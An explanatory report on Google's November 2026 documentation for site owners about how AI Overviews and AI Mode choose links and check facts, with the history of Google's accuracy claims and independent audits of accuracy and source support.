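# Google's November 2026 documentation on how AI Overviews choose links and check facts

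## What Google published on 24 November 2026

Google Search is the world's dominant search engine, and since 2024 it has placed artificial intelligence (AI) answers above many of its search results. On 24 November 2026, Google published a group of pages for website owners about how it ranks web pages, how it chooses which pages its AI answers link to, how it checks those answers for accuracy, and how a site can limit the use of its content in AI.

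The pages mainly cover AI Overviews and AI Mode. AI Overviews are AI-written summaries with links that Google shows on some search results pages. AI Mode is Google's conversational search, which answers at length and takes follow-up questions. Google calls these and similar features "Search generative AI features", a group that also includes the AI Overviews in Discover, its feed of suggested articles.

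### The pages and where they stand

Schwartz (2026), in *Google Search Ranking Hub, New Ranking Principles, Feedback & AI Training Control*, a report for the trade news site Search Engine Roundtable, listed the new and revised pages on the day they appeared. Five carry most of the substance:

- The Google Search ranking hub is the entry point for site owners, with guidance on ranking systems, notice of coming changes, a status dashboard and routes for feedback in one place.
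- "Our principles for ranking results" is Google's general statement of what its ranking systems aim at and how it tests them.
- "Attribution and factuality in Search generative AI features" is for site owners who want to know how Google picks the links in AI answers, how it checks the answers, and what they can do when it credits their content wrongly.
- "Control how your content is used for generative AI" is a guide to the difference between training a model and grounding its answers, and to the settings that affect each.
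- The rewritten description of Google-Extended, a setting that site owners can use to limit AI uses of their content, is the reference text for what that setting covers and what it leaves alone.

The first four are on Google Search Central, the company's documentation site for people who run websites. Its menu lists both AI pages under the fundamentals of search engine optimisation (SEO), which means making pages easy for a search engine to find and rank. The Google-Extended description is on a separate site about crawling, the automated collection of web pages. According to Google's *Changelog* for that site, the crawling documentation is separate because the same crawling system supplies Google Shopping, News, Gemini and the advertising service AdSense as well as Search.

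Google also included existing guidance in the hub, and it reworded its description of Google-Extended without changing how the setting works. As late as September, the description named particular products. *Explaining Google-Extended* (Rijo, 2026) summarised it as covering the training of the Gemini models behind Gemini Apps and Vertex AI, Google's cloud service for developers, and grounding in those products. The new text takes what Google calls a "product-agnostic approach", meant to stay accurate as the technology changes. According to Schwartz, Google still honours the setting as before, and using it neither removes a site from Search nor affects its ranking.

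The documentation appears to be connected to two orders that the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the UK's competition regulator, made in June 2026. The orders require Google to publish this kind of information. The connection is an inference from the dates and wording.

### From the web to an AI answer

A search engine does most of its work before anyone types a query. It starts with a crawler, a program that requests a web page, stores a copy and adds the page's links to the list of pages to request next. Google's main crawler for Search is Googlebot. Site owners can use robots.txt, a plain text file at a fixed address on the site, to ask crawlers to stay away from some or all of their pages.

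The search engine uses the stored copies to build an index, a database that makes the contents of the pages searchable. In its simplest form, it lists the pages on which each word occurs, like the index at the back of a book. For the search "moss roof", the engine looks up each word, and the pages on both lists become the candidates. Google's index holds much more than word lists. *Google Explains How Links Are Selected & Shown In AI Overviews* (Schwartz, 2026) quotes at length from the attribution page, where Google mentions "various signals about topicality, freshness, and more".

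Ranking puts the candidates in order. This is the harder task because a single query may match millions of pages and few people look beyond the first few results. According to Google's guide to its ranking systems, the index contains hundreds of billions of pages and other items, which automated systems weigh "in a fraction of a second". These systems mostly assess individual pages, but they also use signals about the whole site. Searchers usually see the results as a list of links, each with a title and a snippet, a short extract that gives some idea of what the page contains.

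AI Overviews and AI Mode use the same index as ordinary Search and much of the same ranking. Google's attribution page describes them as "integrated directly with Google's core Search ranking and quality systems". Google lays out the process in four steps, from the index to the display of links. For an AI Overview on a web search, the systems first check the ranked results for relevance, then pass snippets from them to a language model, which writes the summary. A page outside the index therefore cannot be used in this process. Google's guide to optimising a website for these features adds that the page must be eligible to appear in ordinary results with a snippet, and that the site must be included in Search generative AI features in Search Console, Google's dashboard for site owners.

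An AI Overview appears automatically at the top of the results, and readers can scroll past it but cannot turn it off. Readers have to click to enter AI Mode, which uses the context of earlier questions to answer later ones. Google connected the two more closely in May 2026, when it added a box for follow-up questions at the bottom of every AI Overview that leads straight into AI Mode. Both are separate from the Gemini app, Google's stand-alone chatbot, although Gemini models generate the answers in all three.

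Google Search handles an estimated 14 billion queries a day, and AI answers appear at the top of most queries in the United States, according to *Google Search*, a 2026 risk assessment by Common Sense Media, a US non-profit that reviews technology for families. Common Sense Media's 2026 census of AI use found that 75% of American teenagers and "tweens" use the AI answers in search results. None of these figures is Google's own count of the people who see AI Overviews or AI Mode, and the 14 billion includes searches that produce no AI answer. If only one search in ten produced an AI Overview, Google would be writing 1.4 billion of them a day.

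### Training and grounding

A web page can enter an AI system in two ways, and much of the argument between Google and website owners depends on which one is involved.

Training uses content to set or adjust a model's parameters, the many numbers that determine what text the model produces. The model processes an enormous amount of text, and a procedure repeatedly makes small changes to the parameters so that the model predicts the text better. A web page used in training affects the same parameters as countless other pages. The model's later output may reflect the page, but the model has no labelled copy of it to look up or link to.

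To ground an answer, the system retrieves pages relevant to the question, gives the model text from them along with the question, and has the model write its answer from that text. This happens at the time of answering and doesn't change the model's parameters. Google's guide uses "grounding" as another name for retrieval-augmented generation, the usual research term, and describes its purpose as better quality, accuracy and freshness.

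Suppose a museum closed at 5 pm when a model was trained, but has stayed open until 8 pm since the beginning of November. Without grounding, the model will probably say the museum closes at 5 pm, if it has retained anything about the museum at all. With grounding, the system fetches the museum's current page, the model reads "open until 8 pm", and the answer can link to that page.

Grounding leaves a record of which documents the model received, so it is the natural basis for attribution, which means linking a statement in an AI answer to the page it comes from. Training leaves no such record and is much harder to undo. A system can stop retrieving a page for new answers as soon as it registers the owner's refusal, but Rijo reports that Google told the CMA it could not feasibly remove content already added to its search AI models.

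A site owner may reasonably want to allow Google to use their content for training but not grounding, or the reverse, and Google's settings separate the two up to a point. The Search generative AI control, a setting in Search Console, withholds a site's content from AI features in Search but has no effect on training, according to Google's help page. PPC Land's *Google gives site owners a toggle to exit AI Overviews* notes that Google directs owners to Google-Extended for training. Google's guidance can still blur the distinction. In its optimisation guide, Google advises owners to keep their content open to crawlers because the models use it "to learn patterns and provide relevant, grounded responses", a phrase that describes both training and grounding.

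### Factuality and claim support

Grounding is supposed to make answers more accurate, and it also gives readers a source to check them against. An AI answer can provide one of these benefits without the other. Factuality is whether the statements in the answer are true, and claim support is whether they match the content of the linked page.

Take an invented answer about a town's swimming pool, with five claims and links to two web pages.

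| Claim in the answer | Is it true? | Does a linked page say so? |
|---|---|---|
| The pool opened in 1934 | Yes | Yes |
| It is 50 metres long | Yes | Yes |
| It is closed on Mondays | No | Yes |
| Children under five swim free | Yes | No |
| The number 12 bus stops outside | Yes | No |

Four of the five claims are true, so accuracy is 80%. The linked pages support three of the five, so claim support is 60%. The claim about Mondays matches its source but is false, because the pool changed its hours and nobody updated the web page. The claims about children and the bus are true, but the linked pages don't support them. The model may have picked them up in training or from a page that Google did not link.

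Only two claims, or 40%, are both true and supported. This figure can't be worked out from the accuracy and claim support percentages. If the claim about Mondays had been true and the one about the bus false, accuracy and claim support would still have been 80% and 60%, but the overlap would have been 60%. A high score on either measure is therefore weak evidence of a high score on the other.

The scores also depend on how an evaluator divides the text into claims. If the answer had put the pool's age and length in one sentence, and the evaluator had counted that sentence as one claim, there would be four claims in all. Accuracy would drop to 75% and claim support to 50%, even though the answer's content would be the same. Percentages from different tests are therefore hard to compare unless the evaluators count claims in the same way.

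Attribution is a weaker property than claim support. An answer has complete attribution if every sentence ends in a link, even if half of the linked pages contain nothing relevant. Google aims for attribution, claim support and factual accuracy. In the summary at the head of *Attribution and Factuality in Search Generative AI Features*, it promises to explain how it "checks that responses and links are accurate", which covers both the truth of the answer and the fitness of the link. In the body of the page, as Schwartz quotes it, Google says the model links to pages that "support the information in the response", and calls this corroboration. Outsiders can test this claim of support by reading the linked pages.

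A model that invents details needs better checks on its output, while one that copies an outdated page needs a better page, which is partly up to the site owner. Google therefore advises owners to correct factual errors and update their pages when information changes.

### What the choice of links means for readers and publishers

Links are a reader's main way to judge an answer, because the tone is the same whether the answer rests on a hospital's advice or a stranger's post. Common Sense Media criticised both products for treating forums and social media posts as equal in authority to medical institutions and peer-reviewed research. Links let a reader notice this if they lead to the pages behind the answer. Google presents links as a large part of what makes the products useful. In *5 new ways to explore the web with generative AI in Search*, Budaraju (2026), a vice president of product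 management for Search, said the AI features are most helpful when they make it easy to reach "authentic voices" and useful information across the web.

Links affect publishers' income. The UK orders define a publisher as anyone who makes content available on the web, which includes a plumber with a website or a hobbyist with a blog as well as a newspaper. Many publishers earn money from advertising, subscriptions or sales only when someone visits their site. An ordinary list of results gives searchers a reason to visit because most of the content is on the publishers' sites. An AI answer provides much of that content on Google's own page, so searchers may not need to visit. A publisher whose page helped ground the answer but who received no link is unlikely to get a visit from it.

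In June 2026, Google's *New opportunities, control and insights for website owners* announced the Search Console control and stated that sites that opt out would get no traffic or impressions from the AI features. An impression is one appearance of a site's link before a user. Google warns owners on its help page that content from other sites will remain available in the features and "may appear similar to yours".

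Publishers who stay in can now use Search Console to see their "impression share", which Google defines as how often AI responses for a group of related queries included a link to their site. If Google wrote 200 such responses in a month and 30 linked to a gardening site, that site's share would be 15%.

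## 2024 to May 2026: what Google said earlier about sources and accuracy

In May 2024, Google first explained in detail how web results support its AI answers. It was under pressure to do so because the launch of AI Overviews had gone badly.

### The launch and the errors of May 2024

AI Overviews began reaching all users in the United States on 14 May 2024, after a trial in Search Labs, where users can test Google's experimental features. In *Generative AI in Search*, Reid (2024), Google's head of Search, predicted that hundreds of millions of people would have access that week and over a billion by the end of the year. Reid also claimed that people who saw AI Overviews visited a wider range of websites, and that a page linked in an AI Overview got more clicks than it would have got as an ordinary listing for the same query. Reid gave no data for either claim.

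Within days, people were sharing absurd answers on social media. A reporter for the Associated Press (2024) asked whether cats had been on the moon and read that "astronauts have met cats on the moon, played with them, and provided care". According to the BBC's *Glue pizza and eat rocks* (2024), Google told people who wanted cheese to stick to pizza that they could use "non-toxic glue", and told others that geologists recommend eating one rock a day. Some of these answers appeared to come from comments on the discussion site Reddit or from The Onion, a satirical newspaper. Google called them "isolated examples" and said that most of the queries were very uncommon and that some of the screenshots were fake.

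One error was more serious than the jokes about glue. When Melanie Mitchell, an AI researcher at the Santa Fe Institute, asked how many Muslims had been president of the United States, Google falsely answered that there had been one, Barack Obama. It cited a chapter in an academic book by historians, but the chapter only mentioned the conspiracy theory about Obama's religion and didn't endorse it. Readers who saw the citation and didn't check the book could have thought that historians supported the claim.

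### Google's explanation of 30 May 2024

Google replied on 30 May that it had designed AI Overviews to include only information "backed up by top web results". It said they therefore generally don't "hallucinate", or make things up, as other products based on language models might. Google said the usual causes of errors are a misread query, a misread nuance of language on a web page, or a shortage of good information.

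Google illustrated the shortage with the question of how many rocks to eat. Practically nobody had asked it before the screenshots spread, and hardly any serious page discussed it, a situation Google calls a "data void". A company that makes geological software had republished a satirical article on the subject, and the AI Overview "faithfully linked" to it. The answer was nonsense even though the linked page supported it, so requiring web results to back every statement can't ensure accuracy when the results themselves are unreliable.

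The Obama answer fits Google's account less well because the cited chapter didn't support it. Google conceded that in "a small number of cases" AI Overviews had misinterpreted the language on web pages. Chirag Shah, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, told the Associated Press that even if Google was "technically not making stuff up", it was putting false information into its summaries. He thought this was worse than an ordinary chatbot error because people had trusted Google's search for decades.

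Google said it had made more than a dozen technical improvements, and it described several:

- It got better at detecting nonsensical queries that shouldn't produce an AI Overview, and it limited the use of satire and humour.
- It limited the use of content written by users, such as forum posts, in answers where that content could mislead.
- It stopped showing AI Overviews for some kinds of query where they had not proved helpful.
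- It refined the rules for when they appear on health queries. For hard news, it already aimed not to show them.

All of these changes affect either which queries get an AI answer or which pages the answer draws on. Google did not mention comparing the finished answer with the pages it links to, a step that would have caught the Obama error.

Before and after the changes, the Associated Press asked Google which wild mushrooms to eat and showed the answers to Mary Catherine Aime, a professor of mycology at Purdue University. Aime found the first answer mostly correct, but it stressed looking for puffballs with solid white flesh, which many potentially deadly lookalikes also have. The answer of 31 May was different but still "problematic". The fixes had not solved this case, but one question is not enough to judge how well they worked in general.

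### An accuracy claim without a figure

In the same post, Google said its tests showed that AI Overviews were "on par" in accuracy with featured snippets, the extracts from web pages that Search sometimes displays prominently with a link. Google published no accuracy rate for either feature, so the comparison doesn't show how often AI Overviews are wrong.

The only error rate in the post is for content policy violations rather than factual errors in general. Google found violations on fewer than one in 7 million unique queries that produced an AI Overview. It defined these as answers that were potentially harmful, obscene or otherwise against its policies. Some false answers count as violations, and Google treated the Obama answer as one. But an AI Overview that gave the wrong year for the opening of a bridge would probably not count.

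Google made the same comparison in January 2026, after the Guardian reported that health experts had found misleading medical advice in AI Overviews. Google responded that the accuracy of AI Overviews was "on a par" with other Search features, including featured snippets, according to Search Engine Journal.

In April 2026, Google wrote to a committee of British MPs that had asked for more information after a hearing on misinformation. Google called the factual accuracy of AI Overviews and AI Mode "an objective indicator", then quoted test scores for Gemini 3, the model behind them. Gemini 3 Pro had scored 72.1% on SimpleQA Verified, a test of factual correctness. That score is for the model alone, while the accuracy of AI Overviews also depends on what Search retrieves and passes to the model. Scores for the two can differ widely. When the start-up Oumi tested AI Overviews on a similar set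 of questions in February, it found 91% of the answers correct, as The Decoder reported. The committee published the letter on 17 June as *Correspondence from Google* (2026), so website owners could not have read it in May.

Google was blunter with ordinary users. Its help page, *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews*, warned that AI Overviews "can and will make mistakes" and told people to check important information in more than one place.

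### The 2025 paper

Google published *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search* in March 2025, when AI Mode was an experiment that people had to sign up for. It was Google's fullest account of sources and accuracy before the November pages.

Google repeated there that AI Overviews only show information supported by high-quality web results. It said it sets "an even higher bar" for the sources behind answers to "Your Money or Your Life" queries, its name for topics where the quality of information is critical, such as health. It did not explain what standard those sources have to meet. It also promised that many of these answers would tell people when to seek expert advice. Gregory quoted that promise in the Guardian in February 2026 while reporting that Google played down such warnings.

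Google said it tested answers by using its long-standing programme of human quality raters, comparing versions side by side, and having people try to provoke bad answers before launch. It assessed answers for factuality, length, format and clarity. It reported "major gains in areas like factuality and freshness" since the first trials, but again gave no figures.

The most technical passage describes how Google trained AI Mode. Google used reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers, receives a score for each, and has its parameters adjusted to make high-scoring answers more likely. The training rewarded statements that were likely to be accurate and "backed up by inputs". These two goals are close to factuality and claim support, but not quite the same, because the inputs can include material that readers never see as a link, such as facts from the Knowledge Graph, Google's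 database of people, places and things. Google didn't explain how it decided during training whether a statement was accurate. Rewarding good answers in training also only makes them more likely, and doesn't check the answer that a particular person receives.

Google was fairly open about the limits of AI Mode. It said the system might, in rare cases, confidently present false information, and might misinterpret a page or miss its context. If most of the web takes one side of a question, the answer may take that side too. The wording of a question can also change the answer. Google's example compared "Why is an iguana a good pet?" with "Why isn't an iguana a good pet?". Both answers could link to real pages that support them, and a reader who asked only one of the questions would see only one side.

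According to the paper, AI Mode could also find more supporting pages than before through query fan-out, which means running several related searches to answer one question. Google expected AI Mode and AI Overviews to show different links for the same query because they used different models and techniques. It was also training its models to add a link when the reader might want to do something on a website, such as book tickets, though such a link isn't evidence for anything in the answer.

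### Five changes to links, 6 May 2026

For the next year or so, Google said more about how links looked than about how it chose them. In her post of 6 May 2026, Budaraju announced five changes to AI Mode and AI Overviews:

1. Many answers now end with suggestions for further reading on other sides of the topic. Someone who has asked how cities add green space might see a case study of a restored stream in Seoul.
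2. Google labels links to news sites that the reader subscribes to. Budaraju said that people in early tests were "significantly more likely" to click these links, but didn't say by how much.
3. Answers include previews of online discussions, social media posts and other first-hand accounts, with the name of the writer or community. A question about photographing the northern lights might bring up advice on exposure time from a photography forum.
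4. More links appear inside the answer, next to the text they relate to.
5. On a desktop computer, a reader who moves the pointer over one of these links sees a preview with details such as the site's name or the page's title.

Search Engine Roundtable reported in *Google Improves Links Within AI Mode & AI Overviews In 5 Ways* (2026) that Google had already tested some of these link changes in public.

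Links next to the text make an answer easier to check, because the reader doesn't have to guess which link in a group at the end goes with which statement. But a nearby link may not be a source. Budaraju gave the example of an answer about cycling down the California coast, with a link to a blog post of training suggestions beside the point about daily mileage. That post may help someone prepare for the ride without mentioning the mileage.

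The forum previews bring back some of the material that Google restricted in 2024, after an AI Overview suggested putting glue on pizza. Google now names the person or community the advice comes from, so readers can decide how much weight to give it.

### The guide of 15 May 2026

Nine days later, Google announced a guide for site owners on how to appear in its AI features. In it, Google called its method grounding, or retrieval-augmented generation. The 2025 paper had described the method without naming it. The guide also gave an example of query fan-out, in which a question about a weedy lawn leads to separate searches for herbicides, chemical-free methods and prevention. DemandSphere, which sells software for monitoring search results, called this explanation clearer than anything Google had published before.

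Google wrote much of the guide to counter advice from a new industry known as answer engine optimisation or generative engine optimisation. It said site owners don't need to create special text files for AI systems, break pages into small pieces or rewrite them in a style meant for machines. Instead, it advised them to write things that others can't easily copy. Google's example of a weak page was "7 Tips for First-Time Homebuyers", and it preferred a first-hand account of a couple's decision to waive a house inspection and what they learned about the sewer line.

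On the same day, Google changed its spam policies to make clear that they cover AI answers. Google now counts "attempting to manipulate generative AI responses in Google Search" as spam, and a site that breaks the policies may rank lower or disappear from results. PPC Land (2026) pointed out that Google was applying existing rules rather than adding new ones. One existing rule, the policy on mass-produced content, is directly relevant to query fan-out because it prohibits making a separate page for every related search mainly to influence rankings or AI answers.

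In a 2024 letter published by Rep. Schiff's office, members of the US Congress asked Google whether businesses could optimise their content to get into AI Overviews "regardless of accuracy". Google's spam policies forbid various kinds of manipulation, but an honest page with a wrong date doesn't break them. As late as July 2026, Google's guide had no advice about factual accuracy. By 4 December, Google had partly answered the question by adding a recommendation to check pages for errors and a link to the new attribution page.

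### What site owners still could not find out

At the end of May 2026, a site owner could learn what made a page eligible for a link in an AI answer, but not why Google chose one eligible page over another. If twenty sites explained equally well how to descale a kettle and the AI Overview linked to three, the owners of the other seventeen could not learn from the guide what their pages lacked.

Site owners couldn't see the related searches either. DemandSphere noted that Google had not explained how the model picks them and that they didn't appear in Search Console. The company sells a tool that tries to reconstruct them, so it had an interest in pointing this out.

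Site owners also couldn't measure how often AI answers linked to them. Google's *AI features and your website*, as it stood on 26 May, stated that Google counted these appearances in the general "Web" total. A bakery with 10,000 impressions and 200 clicks in a month couldn't tell from that total whether AI answers accounted for most of them or none. It therefore couldn't test Reid's claim that links in AI Overviews get more clicks, or Google's later claim that visitors from those links stay longer.

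Google's documentation for site owners gave troubleshooting steps for people who had restricted the use of their content and still saw it in AI answers, but none for people whose pages Google had credited with something they never wrote. Like any reader, those owners could press the thumbs-down button under an AI Overview and report a problem.

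## February to July 2026: outside tests of sources and accuracy

Google hadn't published an accuracy rate for AI Overviews, but outsiders did in 2026. The best-known figure is 91%, from a test in February. In the same test, more than half of the correct answers contained something the linked passages didn't support.

### How often the answers are right

Oumi, a start-up that sells tools for building AI models, tested AI Overviews at the request of the New York Times. It ran the 4,326 questions of the SimpleQA benchmark through Google Search in October 2025 and again in February 2026. According to The Star's *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?* (2026), a syndicated copy of the Times article, accuracy was 85% in the first round and 91% in the second. Between the rounds, Google had replaced Gemini 2 with Gemini 3 for the most complex questions.

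SimpleQA is a set of short factual questions from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. Each has one answer that shouldn't change over time, such as who received a certain engineering award in 2010. Two people had to reach the same answer independently before a question went into the set (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024, *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*). To make the set hard, the question writers looked at answers from four OpenAI models and kept a question only if at least one model got it wrong.

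Oumi scored only 1,609 AI Overviews in the February round, far fewer than the 4,326 searches. *Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* (Webb, 2026) describes a program that typed each question into Google, took a screenshot of the AI Overview and copied the passages it linked to. OpenAI's GPT-5 then compared the answer with the reference answer. Oumi kept only the AI Overviews whose links all led to specific passages that the program could find. The discarded answers may have been better or worse than the ones it scored.

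"Accurate" here means that the AI Overview answered the question correctly, even if it got other details wrong. Search Engine Land's *Google AI Overviews* mentions an answer that gave the right age at death for Dick Drago, a former baseball pitcher, but the wrong date. If the question had asked only for his age at death, Oumi would have scored that answer as correct.

Google spokesman Ned Adriance told the Times that the study had "serious holes" and didn't reflect what people search for. Google also pointed out that some reference answers in the SimpleQA benchmark are wrong.

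Some of the benchmark's reference answers are wrong, which could account for some of the nine points of error that Oumi measured, but probably not most of them. Wei and colleagues had a third person answer 1,000 of the questions and estimated from the results that about 3% of the benchmark was faulty. If every faulty question had caused a right answer to be marked wrong, the true accuracy in February would have been about 94%. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google researchers later built a cleaner version with 1,000 questions. They removed many near-duplicates, including most of the 119 questions about when Colombian municipalities were founded. When they resolved conflicts between sources and accepted a range for numerical answers, Gemini 2.5 Pro's score rose from 54.0% to 58.4%. It fell to 55.6% when they dropped the easiest questions, close to its 55.1%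 on the original set. The faults were also present in both of Oumi's rounds, so they can't explain the improvement from October to February.

Google has a stronger case that SimpleQA's questions differ from what people search for. A third of the answers are dates, and few people use Google mainly to look up obscure dates. But unusual questions can be easier or harder than ordinary searches. These are hard for a model working from memory, but a system with a search engine has a good chance of finding the answers, because Wikipedia was a source for about 3,500 of the 4,326. Google also relies on such questions itself, as it did in its letter to British MPs the same month.

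Common Sense Media tested other kinds of questions between 19 May and 1 July 2026, using accounts set up for children of 11 and 15 in the San Francisco Bay Area. On questions with a known answer, such as who holds an office, AI Overviews were right 85% to 90% of the time and AI Mode 90% to 100%. On news from the previous few days, both were fully accurate only about 75% of the time. Their other answers usually got the general story right but the details wrong. During a disease outbreak, for example, they named the right disease but gave case numbers that didn't match the official count.

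Questions with a false premise produced the worst results. When the testers asked about events that hadn't happened, AI Mode rejected the premise about 80% of the time and AI Overviews only about half the time. One prompt asked about a nonexistent Supreme Court ruling on student data privacy "last Thursday", and an AI Overview described a unanimous decision and named a defendant. SimpleQA contains no such trick questions, so a high score on it is weak evidence of how well Google handles them. The samples were fairly small, because the testers used 280 prompts on news and invented events in total, across both features and both kinds of account. Google saw a draft and said it had made changes to address some of the prompts, but Common Sense Media had not verified those changes before publication.

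These results suggest that the type of question can matter more than the version of the model. The upgrade to Gemini 3 raised scores by about six points in Oumi's test, while the gap between settled facts and fresh news was 10 to 15 points for AI Overviews in Common Sense Media's tests. Digital Today noted that Google may use different models for different queries, so a single test may cover more than one model. In Common Sense Media's history tests, 43% of repeated queries produced answers that differed in accuracy, depth or some other important way.

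Only one of the studies bears directly on Google's comparison with featured snippets. *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,508 searches about pregnancy and baby care, and people, not a model, judged the answers. When an AI Overview and a featured snippet appeared on the same page, they were inconsistent in 33% of cases. This figure doesn't show which of them was wrong, and the two could still be equally accurate overall.

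Hu and colleagues tested two other points from Google's 2025 paper. Despite Google's promise about expert advice, only 11% of the AI Overviews in the study contained any medical safeguard. But the researchers found no evidence of the problem in Google's iguana example, as AI Overviews didn't become more positive or negative to match the question.

### Whether the linked pages support the answers

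Oumi used its own model, HallOumi++, to check whether the linked passages supported each claim in an AI Overview. In the February round, the passages supported 67% of 4,876 claims. Thirty-nine percent of the AI Overviews were correct and fully supported, and another 52% were correct but contained at least one unsupported claim.

The Times reported that the share of correct answers that were not fully supported rose from 37% in October to 56% in February. Webb's figures show that these percentages come from the 158 queries for which Oumi could score an answer in both rounds. They are also shares of all 158 answers, including the wrong ones; as shares of the correct answers alone, they would be about 42% and 60%. The rise is still unlikely to be due to chance, and the figure for the full February sample of 1,609 was 57%, so "more than half" is right either way. But the evidence that support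 got worse under Gemini 3 comes from a small and selective group of queries.

In one of the newspaper's examples, an AI Overview said Bob Marley's home became a museum in 1987. The museum opened in 1986, but a reader could not have confirmed that from the links. The first led to a Facebook post that didn't give an opening date, the second to a travel blog that was vague about the date, and the third to a Wikipedia page that gave both years. In another case, Google said there was no record of Yo-Yo Ma's induction into the Classical Music Hall of Fame, even though it linked to the organization's website, which lists him as a member.

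Google's links often lead to a particular passage on a page, and Oumi's strict test compared the answer only with that passage and the page's title and address. A claim counted as unsupported if its support appeared only elsewhere on the page. Webb acknowledged that Google may give its model other text from the page, or sources that readers never see. The 67% is therefore best read as the share of claims that a reader could confirm from the linked passage without searching the rest of the page.

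A much larger audit compared the answers with whole pages and got a better result. For *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) collected 7,583 AI Overviews between 13 March and 21 April 2026. They ran searches that were trending in the United States, using a fresh browser each time so that earlier searches couldn't affect the results. A language model, Grok 4.1 Fast, split the AI Overviews into 98,020 claims, compared each claim with the text of all the pages linked in the same AI Overview, and gave it one of five labels.

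| Label | Share of claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 84.6% | Ryan Coogler won his first Oscar for the screenplay of *Sinners*. A linked page confirms it. |
| Vague | 4.4% | The 2026 Oscars would end at about 10:30 pm. A linked page gives that time for the 2025 ceremony. |
| Ambiguous | 1.4% | The film *Good Grief* came out in 2024. One linked page gives 2023, another 2024. |
| Incorrect | 2.7% | The Artemis II mission orbits the Moon. The linked pages describe a loop around it without entering orbit. |
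| Omitted | 7.0% | Tickets for the Coachella festival are available on AXS. No linked page mentions AXS. |

Xu and colleagues counted claims with the first two labels as supported and those with the other three, 11.0% of the total, as unsupported. Some of the unsupported claims may still be true. AXS, for example, may well have sold Coachella tickets.

The true figure for unsupported claims is probably below 11%. The program didn't read pages on social media and video platforms, so it couldn't confirm anything that came from them. If those pages had supported every doubtful claim in the AI Overviews that cited them, the unsupported share would have dropped to about 5.3%. The program also had trouble with weather claims because Google takes temperatures and forecasts from live data, and the numbers had changed by the time the program fetched the linked page, often hours or days later. This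 is why only 48% of claims in the climate category had support, compared with 95% in health and 94% in politics.

Both tests used one language model to mark another's work, which is an obvious worry. Xu and colleagues asked two people to recheck 100 of the model's verdicts. After settling their differences, the two checkers agreed with the model on 98. The step that split answers into claims missed about 17% of the facts in a sample of 100 AI Overviews. Oumi checked its support model by hand on only 25 answers.

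The two tests' results are closer when counted by whole answers instead of claims. In the larger audit, 42% of AI Overviews had support for every claim, while 39% in Oumi's test were correct and fully supported. Answers in the audit averaged about 13 claims, compared with three in Oumi's test, so they had more chances to include an unsupported claim. If each claim had an independent 89% chance of support, about 22% of answers with 13 claims would have been fully supported. The real share was higher because unsupported claims tended to cluster in the same answers. The figure for claims helps readers decide whether to trust a single sentence, but those who plan to copy out a whole answer need the figure for answers.

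Xu and colleagues found that the quality of the linked sites was largely independent of the share of supported claims, which fits the case of Yo-Yo Ma. Better sources would therefore not fix all of these problems.

### Which sites get the links

Google had said AI Overviews were based on "top web results". Xu and colleagues tested this by checking whether the sites linked in AI Overviews also appeared among the ordinary results for the same search. On average, 32% of the linked sites were among the first five results, 48% were among the first ten, and 70% were on the first page. The study compared sites, such as bbc.co.uk, rather than individual pages, so the overlap in pages can only be the same or lower.

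The data from Xu and colleagues' audit don't establish their conclusion that Google chooses sources for AI Overviews by a mechanism separate from its ranking. With query fan-out, a page can rank first for one of the related searches and be missing from the first page of results for the original query, so the same ranking systems could have chosen both the AI Overview links and the first-page results. Xu and colleagues couldn't see the related searches, so they couldn't tell which explanation was right. For site owners, either explanation means that a site can get a link without ranking on the first page, and that a high rank doesn't guarantee one.

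Linked sites that were missing from the first page had slightly higher credibility scores than those that were on it, averaging 0.76 compared with 0.72. Xu and colleagues scored the sites on a scale from 0 to 1 that combines several sets of credibility ratings for news sites. Reuters scores 1.00 on this scale and Facebook scores 0.41.

AI Overviews also scored higher than ordinary results as a whole, with an average of 0.73 for their links and 0.61 for all the links on the first page. This comparison makes AI Overviews look better than they should, because the first pages in the audit had about 32 links each, and half of those led to social media, video or similar platforms. AI Overviews had no advantage over the results at the top of the page, where most people look. The first ordinary result averaged 0.78, against 0.74 for the AI Overviews on the same searches, and the first three results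 together were also slightly ahead. The scale covered only 60% of the links in AI Overviews and 49% of those on the first page.

Aral, Li and Zuo (2026) had earlier reached the opposite conclusion about source quality in *The Rise of AI Search*. They ran the same 12,000 queries from 243 countries in 2024 and 2025 and found that AI answers linked to significantly more low-credibility sources than ordinary search did. Xu and colleagues suggested that the results differed because Aral and colleagues sorted sites into broad classes instead of scoring them. That explanation is doubtful, because AI Overviews still scored higher when Xu and colleagues rescored their own data with ratings from the database that Aral and colleagues had used. The difference more likely came from the choice of searches, the year, and the decision to count every link on a crowded first page.

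Aral and colleagues also found that AI answers showed references 92% of the time on most subjects but only 50% of the time on Covid. By contrast, every AI Overview that Xu and colleagues collected in 2026 had at least one link.

Estimates of how much Google relies on users' posts differ by a factor of two. Xu and colleagues traced 14% of links to platforms such as YouTube, Facebook and Reddit. Common Sense Media's figure was 29% of more than 2,100 links, but it also counted other forums and asked the kinds of question children ask, so the two figures don't conflict. In Oumi's test, Facebook was the second most cited source and Reddit the fourth. Facebook made up 5% of the sources in accurate answers and 7% in inaccurate ones, a gap too small to blame it for the errors.

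A single unreliable page can be enough to produce a false answer. Thomas Germain, who co-hosts a BBC podcast, published a blog post that ranked him first among technology journalists at eating hot dogs, based on a championship he had made up. A day later, Google's answer to a search on the subject ranked him first and cited the invented championship. Adriance replied that most such examples are searches that people wouldn't actually make. He has a point, since hardly any other page could have contradicted Germain. The same kind of data void was behind the advice to eat rocks in 2024.

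### How often AI Overviews appear

The studies also differ widely on how many searches produce an AI Overview, mostly because they used different queries. Two further studies based their figures on people's own searches. Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, ran an experiment with American desktop users, and *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) reported on a user panel's browsing.

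| Study | Searches | Share with an AI Overview |
|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Trending searches in the United States, March and April 2026 | 14% |
| *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* | A panel's own searches | 18% |
| Agarwal and Sen | American desktop users' own searches, January and February 2026 | 42% |
| Aral and colleagues | Queries from nine collections of searches, run for the United States in 2025 | 67% |
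| Hu and colleagues | Questions about pregnancy and baby care | 84% |

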